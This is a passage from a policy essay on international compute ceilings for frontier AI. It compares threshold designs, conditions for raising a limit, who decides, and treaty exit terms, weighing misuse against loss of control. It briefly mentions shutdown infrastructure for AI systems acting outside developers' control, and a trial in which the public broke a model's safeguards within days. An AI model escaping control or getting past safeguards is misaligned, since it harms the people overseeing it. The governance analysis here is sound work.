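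Governments could instead set tiers, with monitoring or narrow bans at low compute and a general ban higher up. Under MIRI's tiers, the biology model would need approval and monitoring, and the general model would be illegal. MIRI and Aguirre both worry mainly about loss of control, but Aguirre's tiers are a thousand times higher. *How to Catch a GPU* lists them as licensing or monitoring from 10^25 FLOP and a ban above 10^27. Under these tiers, nobody would check the biology model, and the general model would be legal under supervision because it is exactly at the limit.

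MIRI's inspectors could examine the biology model's training data but might still miss its potential for misuse. Their list of approved methods is meant to catch research toward superintelligence, and an ordinary method applied to dangerous data would pass that check. MIRI's draft also allows a presumption of approval for medical technology, which might cover a model that designs harmless viruses to deliver gene therapy, although a biosecurity expert would want to examine such a model closely. A tier against misuse would therefore need its own rule, perhaps a lower threshold for biology models like the one in Biden's order, or a license requirement for training on data about viruses that infect people.

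The third design uses a compute ceiling to guard against loss of control, and measures that don't depend on compute to guard against misuse. The second half of Anthropic's framework lists many such measures. Companies that sell DNA or make benchtop DNA synthesizers would screen orders. Governments would set up systems to detect unfamiliar pathogens, stockpile reusable respirators for essential workers, and invest in antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. They would also fund their cybersecurity agencies to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws, each in under a week, and keep a reserve of equipment for power and water systems.

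Anthropic calls the equivalent agenda for loss of control "less mature" and names only promising directions, such as infrastructure for shutting down systems that act outside their developers' control. This difference is a good reason to choose the third design, which uses the most burdensome measure only against the danger that has few other remedies. Under that design, the biology model would be legal, but suppliers would screen any DNA its users ordered.

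Scher and colleagues doubt that defenses will be enough. They think some weapons, possibly including biological ones, may be cheap to use and almost impossible to defend against. They also think attackers may have an advantage at first even where defenders eventually win. Anthropic says the most important defenses take years to build. A high ceiling could therefore permit general models that help attackers before the defenses are ready, so governments might want a lower ceiling temporarily.

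| Design | Example | Biology model, 10^23 FLOP | General model, 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | Anthropic, 10^25 FLOP plus revenue or spending | Not covered | Legal to train, but tested; release could be blocked |
| One ceiling | Al Ramiah and colleagues, 10^25 | Allowed | Banned |
| One ceiling low enough for biology | Just below 10^23 | Banned | Banned |
| Low tiers | Scher and colleagues, 10^22 and 10^24 | Watched, needs approval | Banned |
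| High tiers | Aguirre, 10^25 and 10^27 | Allowed | Watched; anything larger banned |
| Ceiling plus other defenses | 10^26 (invented) with DNA screening | Allowed, with checks on DNA orders | Banned |

### What would justify raising the ceiling?

Governments could raise a ceiling against misuse as defenses improve, but algorithmic progress would cancel some or all of the increase. Suppose a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP keeps attackers from getting one harmful skill, and a worse skill would take 10^27 FLOP. After three years, better defenses make the first skill harmless, so the ceiling only has to prevent the second. If training methods have improved threefold a year, the second skill now takes about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and the ceiling can rise less than fourfold instead of a hundredfold. If they have improved tenfold a year, the second skill takes only 10^24 FLOP, and the ceiling has to drop below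 its original level despite the better defenses.

A ceiling meant to prevent loss of control could rise once developers can show that stronger systems stay controllable. This is harder to show than the strength of a defense against misuse, which officials can test at any time, for example by placing suspicious orders with DNA suppliers to see which ones notice. Nobody can test an AI system that the agreement forbids anyone to train, so the evidence has to come from weaker systems.

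Governments could raise the ceiling in small steps and study the new models after each. Going from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP in steps of a little over threefold would take six steps, or six years with a year of study after each. But if methods also improved tenfold a year, each step would equal a thirtyfold increase in compute. To keep the steps small, governments would have to restrict research, as MIRI proposes, or raise the ceiling by less each time.

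Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions for lifting MIRI's restrictions. Alignment researchers might need a record of solving problems over many years and a consensus that their methods work for superintelligence. The world might also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

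Each extra condition for lifting a ceiling can delay its removal. If governments had a 50% chance of meeting each of two independent conditions within ten years, they would have only a 25% chance of meeting both. A single ceiling justified by both misuse and loss of control would have to stay until governments had addressed both risks. With tiered limits, they could relax the rules for biology models once DNA screening was reliable, even if they still had to keep the ban on the largest general models.

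### Who would decide?

Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. Since the United States and China would each have a veto on the council, either could indefinitely block raising the ceiling. Miotti's 2023 draft would have all member states meet at least once a year to review the threshold, according to Scholefield and colleagues.

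The two rationales also call for different experts. Epidemiologists, police and software engineers can judge whether a country could cope with better-equipped attackers. Judging whether a system would stay under control requires people who can examine the most advanced models, and most of these people work for companies that would profit from a higher ceiling. The outside evaluators in Amodei's September plan could help. The head of Google DeepMind endorsed that plan, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026). Anthropic warns in its framework that companies may look for lenient evaluators, and suggests that governments rate evaluators and, in important cases, assign highly rated ones at random.

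An agreement also has to settle who bears the burden of proof, and Scholefield and colleagues contrast two views. Righetti wants tests that would persuade policymakers a model is dangerous, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with its help. Miotti and a co-author, Akash Wasil, want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety." Righetti's approach seems reasonable for most misuse, because researchers can measure how much a model helps and society can usually recover from a mistake. For loss of control, it seems safer to keep the ceiling until developers have provided evidence of safety.

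### Finke's survey of exit conditions

The workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) reviews earlier treaties on weapons, climate and the ozone layer for guidance on how a compute limit might end. None of these treaties sets conditions for declaring its goal met and dissolving the agreement. Their provisions on ending mostly cover a member that wants to leave early.

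Finke proposes four criteria, in order of importance, for a condition that would raise the limit, and grades seven options against them. The condition should be accurate, meaning that governments can satisfy it only if they have really dealt with the danger, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper. It should preserve sovereignty by leaving each country a plausible way out. It should be verifiable, so that everyone can tell when it has been met. Preferably, it should also have worked in earlier treaties.

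| Condition for raising or ending the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the limit has no planned end | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| One shared AI project for the whole world | Medium | Low | High | Low |
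| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a new body specifies later | Not applicable | High | Not applicable | Medium |

Only "progress in preparedness," which includes safety research and society's defenses, gets a high grade for accuracy, and it has no agreed measure. For misuse, Finke suggests requiring that a capable model produce no harmful output when paid testers try to break its safeguards. In one such trial, testers spent 3,000 hours without finding a method that worked on all ten test questions, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. For loss of control, a condition might require researchers to explain a capable model's outputs completely in terms of concepts they have identified inside it.

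Incidents are easier to count. The AI Risk Repository, a public database, listed 370 in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. But a year with few incidents under the ceiling would not show that models trained above it were safe. Finke also warns that someone who wanted to keep the ceiling could cause incidents on purpose.

Finke recommends a fixed period of five years, assuming that China and the members of NATO sign. During this time, a new organization would propose conditions for raising the limit, which would need the parties' approval. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. If the parties couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it.

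The model for this is the Vienna Convention of 1985, whose members committed to research on the ozone layer and agreed on binding limits two years later in Montreal. Because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer thins, Finke would impose the limits at the start and settle only the exit conditions later.

A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest-built frontier data center so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave this clause out.

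MIRI's draft makes leaving much harder. It has no end date and requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. If that country then pursued superintelligence, others could sabotage its data centers or, as a last resort, attack them. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might greatly reduce the risk, but think it might not be long enough.

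A deadline makes it easier for a skeptical government to sign, but it also gives an advantage to the government most eager to resume scaling, which could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the five years to end. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could be enough to approve the next phase, which would weaken this tactic. If the agreement expired, governments would still have had five years to prepare for misuse by stockpiling respirators and improving DNA screening. For loss of control, the ceiling would disappear because diplomats had failed to agree, whether or not anyone had learned to control systems trained with more compute.

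### Leaving the reason vague

Negotiators could avoid some arguments by not saying what the ceiling is for. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend something similar for AI policy in general. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Such agreements suit cases where the underlying disagreement is hard to resolve and action is urgent, and one of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They were writing about scholars who disagreed over whether to focus on AI's near-term or long-term problems, but the argument applies equally well to governments that disagree about misuse and loss of control.

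A vague text could bring in more countries. The preamble of MIRI's draft expresses alarm that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people," and a government that worries mainly about terrorists might refuse to sign a text containing that sentence even if it would accept the ceiling. If time is short, losing an important member because of the preamble would be foolish.

The difficulty comes when one party wants to change the ceiling. Suppose two countries agree to a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, one to prevent biological attacks and the other to prevent loss of control. Four years later, nearly every supplier screens DNA orders and vaccine factories are ready. The first country wants to raise the ceiling to 10^26 FLOP, but the second objects that nobody can yet control the systems this would allow. Each can say it is following the agreement, and if the text is vague, a mediator has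 no way to choose between them.

Finke says the parties must agree on "the underlying reason" as well as the goal if they are to judge whether they have dealt with the danger. Stix and Maas concede much of this. They call agreements without a shared reason a stopgap and warn that they can be brittle, because nobody knows in advance which future question will break them.

A vague text could also make it legally harder for a country to leave. Under the general law of treaties, which Finke quotes, a country can cite a fundamental change of circumstances as grounds for leaving only if, among other things, the original circumstances were "an essential basis" of its consent. The first country in the example would find this harder to prove if the treaty never mentioned biological attacks.

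But stating a reason doesn't guarantee that a treaty will last. Finke compares a compute limit to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own defenses against each other's missiles. Stix and Maas say that scientists prepared the way for the treaty by agreeing on concrete policy goals and spreading a shared understanding of nuclear deterrence. By 2002, the United States was most worried about terrorists and rogue states, and it withdrew, saying that the treaty kept it from defending itself against them.

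Leaving an agreement's reasons vague is also different from leaving its rules vague. Stix and Maas warn against agreements on broad principles alone, such as responsible development, because these commit nobody to anything. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that governments can't pause frontier AI without defining the capability threshold that developers must not pass. Negotiators who fear different dangers would probably disagree about that threshold, so they may have to discuss their reasons anyway.

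A better compromise is to name both dangers and give each its own exit condition. Governments could still disagree about which danger matters more, but they would know what evidence would raise the ceiling and who would assess it. If they can't agree on these conditions, a vague reason is acceptable for a short agreement like Finke's, provided they use the time to negotiate them. It is a poor basis for an agreement with no end date, because the disagreement would eventually surface when some countries believed they had achieved the aim they had joined for.
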